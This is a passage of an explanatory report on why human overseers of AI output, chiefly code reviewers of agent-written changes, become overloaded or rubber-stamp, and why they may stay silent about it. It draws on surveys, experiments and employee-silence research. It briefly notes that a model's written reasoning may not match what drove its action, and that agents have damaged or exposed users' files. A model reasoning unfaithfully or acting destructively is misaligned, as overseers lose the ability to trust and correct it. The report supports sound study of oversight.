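# Why AI oversight staff may fail to report that oversight has become impossible

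## What would it mean for AI oversight to become impossible, and who would have to say so?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having people check what an AI system produces or does, and correct or stop it when it goes wrong. Companies that build AI rely on it, as do the hospitals, banks and employers that use AI. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. But AI systems produce more every year while people read at about the same speed as before, so at some point staff can no longer check the output properly. The managers who depend on those checks find this out only if someone measures it or tells them. The overseers are best placed to tell them, but research on other kinds of workers gives reason to doubt that they always will.

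### The people who check

An overseer is someone whose job includes checking an AI system's outputs or actions and who can object to them or stop them. Code reviewers read changes to a company's software before they go in, and more and more of those changes come from coding agents, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps with little supervision. Approvers grant or refuse an agent's requests to run a command or delete a file. Monitoring staff read the alerts that automatic filters raise about an agent's behaviour and decide which to investigate. Safety testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour in a model before its release. Contractors score a model's answers, and developers use the scores to train or evaluate it. Outside the AI companies, overseers are often professionals with other work to do, such as a radiologist who confirms or overrules a program's reading of a head scan, or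 a recruiter who signs off an automatic ranking of applicants.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats oversight as a deliberate activity that an organisation has to assign people to and train them for. It also divides the work into layers, with one person correcting single outputs as they appear, another watching the system's performance over weeks, and a compliance officer enforcing the rules. Many of the people now doing the checking don't fit that description. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how the ordinary user of an agent becomes its overseer because the agent keeps asking for approval. Since nobody appointed this user as an overseer, there may well be nobody expecting their report.

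Software development offers the clearest view of which stage of oversight carries the most load. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from the researchers' own large technology company, about how they oversee coding agents. The developers set limits beforehand, planned the work with the agent, and reviewed the result, but rarely watched the agent run. They talked most about the final review. A fault missed in planning therefore usually faces only that review, which is the check most affected by the volume of the agent's work.

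### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer is effective if and only if they have causal power (they can intervene), epistemic access (they know enough to see when and how), self-control (they stay focused) and fitting intentions (they want to do the job properly). Each of these is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

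Each condition can fail on its own. The power to intervene is only apparent if the stop button does not work or the organisation routinely ignores the overseer's objections. Knowledge fails when a warning leaves a few seconds to react, or through automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's answer instead of checking for oneself. Attention fails when the work is so uneventful that a normal person cannot stay focused; Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles. For intentions, they imagine a personnel manager whose duty to invite the best candidates can conflict with the duty to guard against unfairness by the ranking software. They add that an overseer who has to file a report after every override may let a doubtful output pass.

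Overload means that staff have more material than they can check properly in the time available. It first limits what they know, but it usually affects their attention and intentions too. Tired people lose attention, and targets can change what staff intend to do because, as Gaube and colleagues note, productivity goals may reward accepting AI output quickly over reading it critically.

Sterz and colleagues also argue that power, knowledge and self-control together make a person morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a responsible one with the right aims. By this test, a reviewer given two minutes for a change that nobody could grasp in two minutes is not responsible for missing a fault, even if their name is on the approval. They may be blamed anyway; Gaube and colleagues warn that overseers can end up as scapegoats for failures that belong to designers or organisations. But a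 reviewer who knows that two minutes is too little, and whose manager would act on hearing it, is by the same test responsible for telling that manager.

### When checking stops working

"Impossible" can cover three different conditions, and they call for different remedies.

The simplest way for oversight to become impossible is for there to be too much to check. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review fails entirely when people are accountable for errors, their capacity to review is limited and grows slowly, and an open population of submitters can produce more with little effort. Once volume persistently exceeds capacity, review continues in name only, and the paper suggests limiting submissions. The argument fits scientific publishing, where anyone may submit, better than it fits a company, where the submitters are largely agents that the company itself runs and could slow down. Management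 can therefore fix overload inside a company, provided it knows about the problem.

Checking may also have become rubber-stamping, which is approving work without the examination that approval is supposed to certify. Habit alone can cause this, even when reviewers are not overloaded. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, and that paid testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted among theirs. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that appear to provide control although the reviewer has no practical capacity for independent judgement. A less extreme problem is degraded review, in which reviewers still check the work but catch far fewer faults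 than the organisation counts on them to catch.

Reviewers may also face work that they can no longer judge, however much time they have. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed described their understanding of agent-written code as very surface-level because they had not written it. That developer could presumably understand the code with effort. Systems of several agents are harder to review, a problem that Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call oversight illegibility in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. The planning behind a decision is spread across many agents and handoffs, no single log records all of it, and the reasoning that a model writes out may not match what drove its action. More reviewers and more hours help little if no reviewer can reconstruct what happened.

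Giving a reviewer one item and a free afternoon can tell these conditions apart. If they now find the faults they had been trying to find but missing, the trouble was overload. If they had the time all along and did not use it, the checking was a formality. If they still cannot find the faults, the work is beyond them. Reid and colleagues propose a similar test, which compares what overseers catch under their normal load with what careful evaluation finds given enough time. When work is beyond anyone's judgement, even careful evaluation is unreliable, and the only faults known for certain are those planted on purpose.

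Only the last condition makes oversight impossible in the strict sense. Overload makes it impossible for the current staff in the hours they have, which has much the same practical effect for a company on a given working day. Rubber-stamping doesn't make oversight impossible, but it hides whether oversight is still possible. One condition can also lead to another. Overloaded reviewers begin to approve by reflex, and Reid and colleagues expect that people who work this way for long enough may lose the skills needed to judge the output.

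### Ten reviewers and 1,600 changes

Suppose a company has ten code reviewers who can each spend 360 minutes a day reviewing, for a total of 3,600 minutes. They can give each change an average of 18 minutes if there are 200 changes that day, but only 2.25 minutes if there are 1,600. An eightfold increase is plausible. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company warns that lines of code overstate the real gain.

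If a proper review takes *m* minutes, the team can do 3,600/*m* of them in a day. At 18 minutes, that is 200 reviews, and 1,600 changes would take 80 reviewers. The 18 minutes may have been generous, since reviewers may have had slack on the quiet days. At 6 minutes, the team could do 600 reviews, which still leaves 1,000 changes a day without a proper review. The ten reviewers can cope with 1,600 changes only if a proper review never needed more than two and a quarter minutes.

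What happens to the excess changes depends on whether the company lets them wait. If it holds every change until someone has reviewed it for 18 minutes, a backlog of 1,400 builds up on the first day and reaches 2,800 on the second. Reporting this backlog takes no courage, because everyone whose work is stuck will complain. Anthropic is describing this outcome when it predicts that human review will become the bottleneck if it cannot keep pace with the code. If the changes aren't allowed to wait, reviewers spend less time on each one so that they can finish them all that day. No backlog forms, so management loses the one sign of overload it would have received without asking.

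The approval log will not replace that sign. An entry typically records the change number, the reviewer's name, the time and the verdict, so eighteen minutes of reading and forty seconds of scrolling produce the same entry. On both days the log shows a human approval for every change. Only the total differs, and the company bought the agents to raise it. A manager could divide the minutes by the changes and get 2.25 minutes per change, which would be a good reason to ask questions, but the average does not show what the reviewers left out. The share of rejections does not settle the matter either because, as Kasneci and Kasneci point out, when reviewers approve most outputs unchanged, the model may be good or the review may be ceremonial.

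An average also doesn't show how reviewers divide their time. The ten reviewers could keep giving 18 minutes to each of the 100 riskiest changes, which uses half the day, and spend the other half on the remaining 1,500 at 1.2 minutes each. This may well be sensible, and Reid and colleagues recommend sorting by risk as an official policy. But when reviewers do it privately, the company has a new policy that no one with authority has agreed to. Reviewers may also sort by something other than risk. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, under 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Participants preferred other approaches, including focusing on borderline grades and, less reassuringly,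 picking the answers that were easy and pleasant to mark. This was a design workshop with no students' results at stake, so it shows how people may respond to such a load, but not how often they do so at work.

### Why management hears nothing

The terms for whether staff report a problem come from research on organisations, much of it in hospitals, and applying them to AI overseers is an inference. Upward voice is choosing to tell someone with more authority about a problem, concern or idea. Employee silence is knowingly withholding such information. *Reading the Wind*, a paper on how leaders' displays of negative emotion affect silence, explains why "knowingly" matters. An employee who makes few suggestions may just have none, whereas a silent employee has something to say and keeps it back. A low count of complaints therefore doesn't show how much employees are withholding.

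Staff may keep quiet about problems that involve no misconduct. *Understanding the Link Between Burnout and Sub-Optimal Care*, an article on healthcare education, lists neglected care and lack of resources among the things hospital staff don't speak up about, and these resemble a review queue that has outgrown its reviewers. Whistleblowing is a narrower kind of speaking up, in which someone reports wrongdoing or danger to a person able to act, inside or outside the organisation. A reviewer who tells the team lead that there are two minutes per change and that nobody reads the tests any more is making a capacity report, which says that checking can no longer meet the required standard but doesn't claim that anyone broke a rule. It would be whistleblowing to tell a regulator that the company certifies reviews it knows do not happen. But if the company has promised its customers that a person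 examines every change, even an honest capacity report comes close to an accusation.

When no report arrives, there are three possible explanations. The overseer may not have noticed the problem. Reid and colleagues observe that oversight can be saturated long before any particular failure gets through, and a reviewer who never sees an approval lead to trouble has little reason to doubt their approvals. The overseer may instead have noticed and kept quiet, out of fear, a sense of futility or some other motive, and only this is silence in the proper sense. Or the overseer may have spoken and nobody acted. *I feel I have no voice*, a study of hospital doctors in Ireland, uses the term "deaf effect" for calls for change that go unheard and unanswered, and *Organizational inaction sustains destructive leadership in healthcare* distinguishes failing to learn of a problem from failing to act on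 a known one.

The three cases can look identical to a senior manager, but a remedy for one may do nothing for another. A confidential hotline is useless to a reviewer who believes the reviews are fine. Planted faults would show that reviewer that the reviews are failing, but they would add little for a team that has already said it cannot cope and got no answer.

In the example of the ten reviewers, an overseer who stays silent withholds which files the reviewers no longer open, which tests they take on trust, and when they stopped expecting to find anything. Management can calculate the workload from the number of changes and the number of people it employs, but it can't get these details from those figures. If anyone knows these details, the reviewers do, and reporting them means describing their own approvals.

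## Are reviewers of AI work already overloaded, and can they tell when their checking fails?

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote publicly that "human code review has become a new bottleneck", in the same account that reported the eightfold rise in merged code per engineer. Line counts probably overstate reviewers' workload less than they overstate productivity, because a careful reviewer has to read the useless lines too.

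### How much there is to check

*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026), a post by three Anthropic staff, reports that the number of changes landing each day in the company's main code repository rose from about 2,500 in May to more than 30,000 in September. No company trains reviewers fast enough to match a twelvefold rise in four months. The post describes manual, line-by-line review at that pace as "incredibly difficult if not impossible".

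In October, Anthropic's economists published *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, a study of the company's own workforce by Wilmers, Catipon, Massenkoff and McCrory (named in Hochstein, 2026, *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*). *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) summarises the findings. By August, the agents that employees started and steered were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. Agents spent about 80% of an interactive session idle, waiting for a person to answer. Even non-technical staff would need more than half the working week just to read everything their agents wrote. Staff responded by building tools to manage the agents, a growing kind of work that the study calls meta-work. One employee described "an army of Claudes", each asking for attention, a line that *Fortune* used as a headline (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

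Management can measure how long agents wait, but not how much of that half-week of reading people actually do. An employee who skips most of the reading shortens that wait.

Anthropic is an extreme case, since it builds the tools and its staff get them first. The best evidence from elsewhere comes from a large multinational software company, where Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). Developers who found it hard to keep up with the volume of reviews outnumbered those who did not by 3.4 to one, and 56% thought keeping up had become harder since AI began writing code, while 22% thought it had become easier. Developers also reported larger code changes and more pressure to review quickly. One interviewee complained that leaders see how fast AI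 can write code but don't plan for reviewing it.

A smaller survey supports the same conclusion. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 45% of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey, so the figure may overstate the problem.

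Some companies have responded by taking people out of the process. Newman and colleagues say that OpenAI and the software company StrongDM have built "factories" in which agents develop software with little or no human involvement. StrongDM's instructions to its agents forbid human review of the code. That policy is at least open, so nobody at StrongDM has to pretend to have read the code.

Even a few changes a day can overload a reviewer if the changes are large. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), an analysis of 978 developers' posts on Reddit and Hacker News, includes a team with 30 changes a day for six reviewers, or five each. In other posts, reviewers describe receiving one or two thousand lines at a time and feeling like the first human being ever to look at them. The general limit is unknown. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a paper on how people and AI systems should hand work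 to one another, leaves open how many agents one expert can reliably oversee without excessive fatigue.

### What the load does to people

Outside software the evidence is thinner. *'Like drinking from a firehose'* reports what Tate and Yang heard at an industry panel they held in New Zealand and from organisations they spoke with. By their account, the person drafting a document used to do about 80% of the work, and the reviewer did the remaining 20% by polishing it. With generative AI, someone who knows little about a subject can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, and an expert then spends hours correcting it, so the reviewer now does more than 80% of the work. Tate and Yang write that reviewers sometimes have to "let it go" because they cannot cope with the speed and volume, which means they are knowingly rubber-stamping the work. These are impressions from conversations,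 not measurements, and the percentages look like round numbers offered to make a point.

Researchers at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the University of California, Riverside, surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies for *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, published in the *Harvard Business Review*. Axios reports that 14% of those who used AI said they had at some point experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond their cognitive capacity. Respondents described a buzzing feeling, mental fog and slower decisions.

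Oversight was the most tiring way of working with AI. The survey defined it as how much AI tools need a worker's direct monitoring, according to the CHRO Association, a body for heads of human resources. People whose AI work required a lot of oversight reported spending 14% more mental effort, and had 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload (Fortune, 2026).

These differences are modest and come from self-ratings taken at one moment. Workers who oversee many agents may have had more demanding jobs to begin with. To answer the question about brain fry, respondents had to diagnose the cause of their tiredness as well as report it. The survey also measured how people felt, not how many faults they missed, and a reviewer who approves everything after a glance may not feel tired at all.

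### How often people approve

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Anthropic's Claude Code, but that rate alone is weak evidence of overload or careless checking, because most of the commands are harmless. Anthropic also reports that when the agent presents a plan for the work instead of asking to run one command, users reject it 39% of the time. The same users evidently do push back when a request is infrequent and they can understand what it means for their project.

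Many users have stopped answering permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have at some time used that mode or told the program not to ask again about shell commands.

Unlike field data, the controlled test that Anthropic commissioned had known right answers. Its 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands overall, but the rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. People guarding their own files may do better, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it sells the automatic check it was comparing them with. Neither limitation easily explains the decline within sessions, although growing bored with a paid task is not quite the same as growing used to a tool at work.

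*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people over time who had each reviewed at least ten code changes by AI agents in public software projects. Most of their 11,429 reviews came from the first seven months of 2025. When the reviews were sorted by the reviewer's experience at the time, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the least experienced tenth to 42.4% in the most experienced tenth. Comments on specific lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review to 0.79. Approvals of changes by human authors in the same projects did not rise over roughly the same months.

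Yu and colleagues read this as habituation, in which repeated good experiences lead reviewers to look less closely. They concede that they had no measure of the agents' quality, but this weakens their conclusion more than they acknowledge. If the agents improved during 2025, reviewers would approve more of their work, leave fewer comments because there was less to comment on, and treat human authors just as before. All three findings would follow even if no reviewer became careless. A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, which supports habituation. But reviewers who had seen many changes by one agent may also have learned which of its habits were harmless. And even the most experienced tenth of reviewers approved fewer than half of the changes, so they were far from approving everything automatically.

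### Two ways of missing a fault

Automation bias and approval fatigue both end in an approval that should not have happened, but they leave the overseer knowing different things.

Automation bias can lead a person to accept a wrong output because the system produced it, or to overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm. The bias develops from good experience, since checks on a system that is nearly always right rarely find anything. *Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks have begun to worry about this, and describes workers with glazed eyes who miss the mistakes of models that are right most of the time. Someone in this state can read an output, think it looks fine, and move on, sincerely believing that they have checked it.

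Approval fatigue sets in when people have seen so many similar prompts that they approve just to make the prompt go away. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, warns designers not to mistake repeated approval for growing trust, since it may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. People who click through for these reasons may well know they are doing so, at least at first, and those who have turned the prompts off certainly know they are no longer checking each request.

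*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents damaged or exposed files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let actions through automatically. In 31, the prompt did not tell the user what they needed to know. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the file contains, so even a careful user can't tell from the prompt what they are agreeing to. Because the study started from incidents, it shows how approvals go wrong but does not measure how often they do.

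How a company describes its AI systems may also affect how carefully people check the systems' work. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with human resources and finance managers and analyzed data from 813 of them. Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents (job descriptions or budget papers) in which the researchers had planted errors. The documents were the same for every group, but one group read that an AI tool had drafted them, another that the author was ALEX-3, an "AI employee" on their team, and a third that the author was Alex, a human employee.

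The label made no detectable difference across the whole sample. It mattered only to managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their organisation charts, a group that made up 23% of managers in the preceding survey. The accuracy score ran from 0 to 1 and combined the share of errors a manager found with the share of their flags that were correct. These managers scored 0.44 with the "tool" label and about 0.07 lower with the "AI employee" label, a fall of roughly 16%. With the "AI employee" label, they also assigned less of the responsibility for the documents to themselves and more to the AI system.

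Popular accounts overstate this result. Neither BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), which reports 18% fewer errors found, nor Rogelberg's *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (2026) mentions that the effect in the March draft of the paper was confined to a subgroup. If the subgroup's share of the experiment was the same as in the survey, the finding is based on fewer than 200 managers divided among three labels. Until someone replicates it, it justifies little more than caution about giving software job titles.

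Another part of the experiment bears more closely on whether reviewers can tell when they have done badly. The managers could ask for an additional review of their documents. When asking cost nothing, 98% of the comparison group asked. The researchers then offered money for asking if the manager had found fewer than half the errors, and took money away if the manager had found most of them. Under those terms, 45% asked. In the subgroup whose accuracy fell, the "AI employee" label raised such requests by about 22 percentage points from a base of 50%. Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, described the behaviour to Rogelberg as "passing the buck". Managers might also have asked because they sensed that they had not looked very carefully and would be rewarded if they were right. The published comparison does not show which explanation is correct.

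### What a single reviewer hears back

Even a reviewer who wants to know how well they are doing will learn little from experience. For example, if 10 of 1,000 items are faulty, a reviewer who approves everything without looking is right 99% of the time. If one fault in ten later comes to light, through a crash or a customer's complaint, and the rest stay hidden or get repaired without anyone tracing them back to the reviewer, the reviewer hears of one mistake in 1,000 approvals on average.

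A careful colleague who catches eight of the ten faults and never rejects a good item is right 99.8% of the time. The table compares these two reviewers with a third who catches half the faults, on the assumption that each missed fault has a one-in-ten chance of surfacing, independently of the others.

| Faults caught out of 10 | Decisions that were right | Mistakes the reviewer hears of, on average | Chance of hearing of none |
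|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0% | 1.0 | 35% |
| 5 | 99.5% | 0.5 | 59% |
| 8 | 99.8% | 0.2 | 81% |

The last column is 0.9 raised to the power of the number of missed faults. A reviewer who examined nothing would get through 1,000 items without a complaint more than a third of the time. Suppose a reviewer doesn't know whether they catch eight faults or none, and thinks the two equally likely. After 1,000 items without a complaint, they should put the chance that they catch eight at 0.81/(0.81 + 0.35), or 70%. That is up from 50%, even though a reviewer who checked nothing would often have had the same record.

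In practice, the feedback reviewers get is usually worse than this. News of a fault comes late, and it often goes to whoever is on call that night instead of the person who approved the change. One developer told Newman and colleagues about an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but would have broken how nearly everyone views their mail, which the team realized only after the code had gone in. That team did find out, while the reviewers in the example never learn about the other nine faults.

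The company can detect failed checking better than individual reviewers can, provided it adds their results together. With 100 reviewers checking 1,000 items each, it learns of about 100 mistakes if they approve everything blindly and about 20 if they review carefully, a difference too large to be chance. But if the agents improve until only 0.2% of items are faulty and the reviewers approve everything, the company again learns of about 20 mistakes. It therefore can't tell from the total alone whether reviewers are checking carefully or the work has improved and nobody is checking. To tell, someone has to know how many faults were in the work to begin with, which is the reason for planting known ones.

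### Where checking holds up

Some reviewers respond to AI-written work by checking it more closely. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of people who review AI-written code changes, found that 125 respondents, or 62.5%, had adopted deeper checks, such as running the code themselves and examining unusual cases, because such code can look clean and still be wrong. Almost as many wanted an explanation from a human author, or a clear human owner, before they would start. These are self-reports, and people who answer a survey on the burden of reviewing may care about reviewing more than most. Still, the results show that experience with AI can make reviewers more suspicious as well as more trusting. Reviewers who refuse to start until somebody can explain the change also return part of the work to the person who submitted it.

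Automated tools can also take over part of the checking. In the test Anthropic commissioned, the automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its success rate did not fall as sessions grew longer. Anthropic also found in its June analysis that if an automated reviewer had checked every code change, it would have stopped about one in three of the bugs that caused earlier incidents on claude.ai. Engineers whom the company rates among the best in the world had missed all of these bugs.

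The Claude Code team has gone furthest. Wang and two colleagues explain that agents there test and review a change before any person sees it, and a program then sets the number of human approvals required at zero, one or two, depending on the risk. Between June and September, the number of changes merged more than doubled, while the share that had to be reversed fell by more than 40%.

This is good evidence that a team can merge far more code without a matching rise in known errors. It doesn't show whether the team's human reviewers still catch what they should. As with the 20 known mistakes in the example above, a falling share of reversals could come from better review, better code, or both, and a fault that nobody discovers leads to no reversal. The team's stated aim is for most changes to involve at most one person, who may be the author, so it has responded to overload partly by asking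 less of human review. An advantage of putting this policy in writing is that reviewers don't need to hide that they didn't read every line, because nobody with authority claims they did.

Automated review has not reduced reviewers' load everywhere. At the company that Newman and colleagues studied, 82% of respondents had used AI for reviewing. Of those who answered, 78% thought it had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% thought it had made them faster. Yet people who used it had no less trouble keeping up with the volume, and if anything slightly more. The most likely explanation is that people turn to AI because they are overloaded, but if the tools had solved the problem, their users should have had less trouble keeping up.

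The work left for people also gets harder. In the same survey, 71% said their reviewing had shifted towards larger questions, such as whether the design is sound and whether the change is needed. Answering those questions requires an overview of the system, but InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the Claude Code team's claim that nobody there keeps a complete picture of the code in their head.

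### How much reviewers know

Reviewers who don't report that they are reading carelessly may be keeping quiet about something they know, because they can observe how carefully they read, but those who don't report how many faults they missed have no way to observe that number.

Many reviewers appear to know when they have not checked AI work thoroughly. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 35% said that at least half the time they had not reviewed as thoroughly as they wanted. 47% said this happened more often than before AI-written code, while 19% said it happened less often. One interviewee said that "lots of people just rubber stamp PRs" (pull requests, which are code changes submitted for review). Another said that "a switch flipped" and the patience to read line by line was gone. In the survey that Kerner reports, only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-written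 changes as thoroughly as human ones. Reviewers disclosed all this when researchers asked them, and the larger survey was anonymous.

So if all the reviewers at that company stayed silent, ignorance could explain the silence of at most about two thirds of them, and probably fewer, because the remaining 65% include people who cut reviews short sometimes but less than half the time. The figure is rough because only 9% of those invited gave usable answers, and overloaded developers may have been more eager to complain than others, or too busy to reply. Newman and colleagues also did not set out to learn whether these reviewers had told a manager. Some surely had, and others may have assumed that management could see the volume for itself, as it plainly could at Anthropic.

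Ignorance better explains why reviewers do not report that their checking has failed. A tester who approved a dangerous command saw no harm result, because the experimenters had changed only the text on the screen, and a working engineer who approves a subtly wrong change usually sees none either. Newman and colleagues heard that reviewers tend to realise only afterwards that a change went in without the review they had wanted to give it. Most staff therefore could not accurately tell a manager whether review still catches what it should, so the manager would learn more by asking whether they still open every file.

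The share of reviewers who don't know that their checking is failing may also grow. When Anthropic (2025) surveyed its engineers, more than half felt able to fully hand over at most a fifth of their work to AI, but engineers were already worried about losing the skills they needed to supervise the rest. Tate and Yang describe a faster route, in which overloaded experts burn out and resign, and the organisation replaces them with junior colleagues who are readier to trust what the AI wrote and sign it off quickly. Because the replacements have never seen more thorough reviews, they may not recognise, as the experts did, that the reviews have become too thin.

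## Why do employees who see a problem keep it to themselves?

The developers who told researchers that they cut reviews short had noticed something their managers would want to know. Employees in many other jobs also notice problems and often don't tell anyone above them. A researcher who has surveyed workers online since 2018 reports in a World Economic Forum article (2022) that they confront a superior about illegal, unethical or hurtful behaviour roughly a third of the time. The rate isn't much higher for operational problems, such as having more reviews than staff can handle. None of the founding studies of employee silence looked at people who check AI systems.

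### How silence becomes normal

Much of the research goes back to *Organizational silence*, in which Morrison and Milliken (2000) tried to explain why whole workforces, not just a few timid people, keep problems from management. Their explanation starts with senior managers, who dislike criticism and find it less credible and more threatening when it comes from subordinates. In *Sounds of Silence*, a shorter version of the argument, they add that many managers hold three unstated beliefs: that employees are self-interested and can't be trusted, that management knows best, and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organization.

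A manager who believes these things has little reason to survey staff or consult them before a decision, and will tend to hear an objection as resistance to change. Employees notice this, talk to each other, and conclude that speaking up is dangerous or pointless, sometimes on little evidence. If someone who voiced dissent then misses a promotion, colleagues may connect the two and spread a rumour that critics get punished, whether or not it is true. Employees who feel shut out also become less committed, which seems to confirm the managers' low opinion of them. Management may also take the silence for agreement.

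Morrison and Milliken expected this pattern to be strongest where top managers have worked together for years, where the hierarchy has many layers, and where the strategy is to keep costs low. According to Knoll's (2021) review of the field, *Silence in Organizations*, they also expected more silence in firms that rely on temporary workers and less in fast-moving industries, which have to adapt quickly. An AI company that releases new models every few months and pays contractors to score their answers fits both descriptions, so the theory gives no clear prediction for it.

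This is a theoretical model, and Morrison and Milliken collected no data to test it as a whole. They proposed that a firm's circumstances shape managers' beliefs, which in turn lead to a climate of silence. Twenty years later, Knoll listed this sequence as still untested, because most later research had looked at individuals and teams. Some findings fit the model. In an *Industry Week* survey of 845 line managers that Morrison and Milliken cite, only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged employees to express opinions openly. But the survey doesn't show that senior managers' beliefs were the cause.

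### What forty employees held back

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees in consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals and other industries for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*. Thirty-four (85%) said that at least once they had felt unable to raise an issue they thought important with their bosses. About half were generally comfortable speaking up, and 23% said flatly that they were not.

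The well-known 85% figure deserves less weight than it gets. It includes people who had kept a problem to themselves only once. The researchers also recruited from four part-time MBA classes and told students beforehand that the study was about how and when people speak to those above them about problems, so people with such experiences may have been more likely to volunteer. The interviews are better evidence of what people withhold and why than of how many people do it.

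Employees most often kept quiet about the poor performance of a colleague or boss, which 37.5% mentioned. Another common subject, at 35%, was problems with how the organisation worked, or ideas for improving it. Only 20% mentioned ethical or fairness issues, perhaps only because these arise less often. So people kept quiet about ordinary workflow as well as about scandals. One man at a non-profit organisation said that when there were holes in the research process, staff generally didn't tell the project directors. A code reviewer who knows which files nobody reads is in a similar position.

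Most interviewees gave several reasons for their silence.

| Reason given | Share of the 40 interviewees |
|---|---|
| Own inexperience, short time in the job or low rank | 32.5% |
| Fear of being seen as a troublemaker or complainer | 30% |
| A structure or culture closed to upward communication | 30% |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 27.5% |
| Futility | 25% |
| Fear of punishment, such as losing a job or promotion | 22.5% |
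| Fear of harming or embarrassing someone else | 20% |
| An unsupportive or unapproachable boss | 20% |

Formal punishment ranks low on this list, below the fear of a bad reputation. Milliken and colleagues explain why reputation could matter so much. Once coworkers see someone as a complainer, they hear even that person's innocent questions as trouble. They trust the person less and leave them out of discussions, which makes it harder for the person to get the cooperation their job requires. A manager's sincere promise that nobody will be punished for speaking up may therefore not remove the main risk, since much of it comes from peers.

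Of the 34 employees who had kept quiet, 26 said that colleagues also knew of the issue and were just as uncomfortable raising it. A woman at an internet consulting firm said, "Everybody knew there was a problem, but people didn't speak up."

In larger surveys, employees cite futility more often than fear. Lean Blog's *Is Fear the Only Reason Employees Don't Speak Up at Work?* (2015) quotes the management researcher Ethan Burris and co-authors on the 2009 Cornell National Social Survey, in which 26% of respondents had withheld problems or ideas because speaking seemed futile and 20% because they feared the consequences. At a large multinational, Burris and co-authors found that futility was 1.8 times as common as fear as a reason for keeping ideas from a direct supervisor. Question wording may explain part of the difference from Milliken and colleagues' results. They asked about occasions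 when people felt *unable* to speak, which brings frightening episodes to mind more readily than occasions when speaking seemed pointless.

### Four motives

Later researchers grouped such reasons into types. Knoll describes a classification with four motives for silence: fear of the consequences for oneself, resignation, the wish to protect other people, and self-interest. Any of these could keep a code reviewer from saying that the team can no longer read what it approves.

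Some reviewers keep a problem to themselves because they fear being thought slow. Others are resigned, having watched earlier complaints lead nowhere, and no longer see the point of reporting. Resignation feels closer to despair than to the tension of fear, and a resigned employee may look calm.

Employees practice protective silence to spare a colleague or supervisor embarrassment or harm. The reviewer might keep quiet out of liking for the team lead, who promised the company's directors that reviews would keep pace. Well-meant silence can still do harm. Knoll recounts a case study by Perlow and Repenning, who followed a start-up from its founding to its closure. The founders disagreed with the managers they had brought in to help handle growth, but held back their views to protect relationships they thought the firm needed to survive. These unspoken disagreements contributed to the firm's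 failure.

Some employees keep quiet out of self-interest, to protect an advantage in knowledge or to avoid extra work. Researchers call this opportunistic silence. Someone who reports that reviews have become superficial may be told to review more thoroughly without being given more time. Anyone who foresees this has a reason to keep quiet other than fear or despair.

Knoll also reports evidence of silence among people who don't want to get involved, and among people who are unsure of themselves and afraid of looking foolish. An employee can also decide to speak and then fail to, because they lack the confidence, the skill or a suitable moment. These types of silence are useful mainly for distinguishing employees whom a guarantee of safety would help from those it wouldn't.

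### Rules nobody wrote down

Some employees keep quiet even when their boss is approachable and nobody has ever suffered for speaking up. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) examined whether this could be explained by beliefs people take for granted about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. They began with interviews at a large corporation, then surveyed people elsewhere to see whether they held the same beliefs. In two further studies, they developed questionnaires to measure five of the beliefs and found that these helped predict silence even after accounting for other measures.

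Put as rules, and with wording partly from the consultancy Agility Visual, the five are roughly these:

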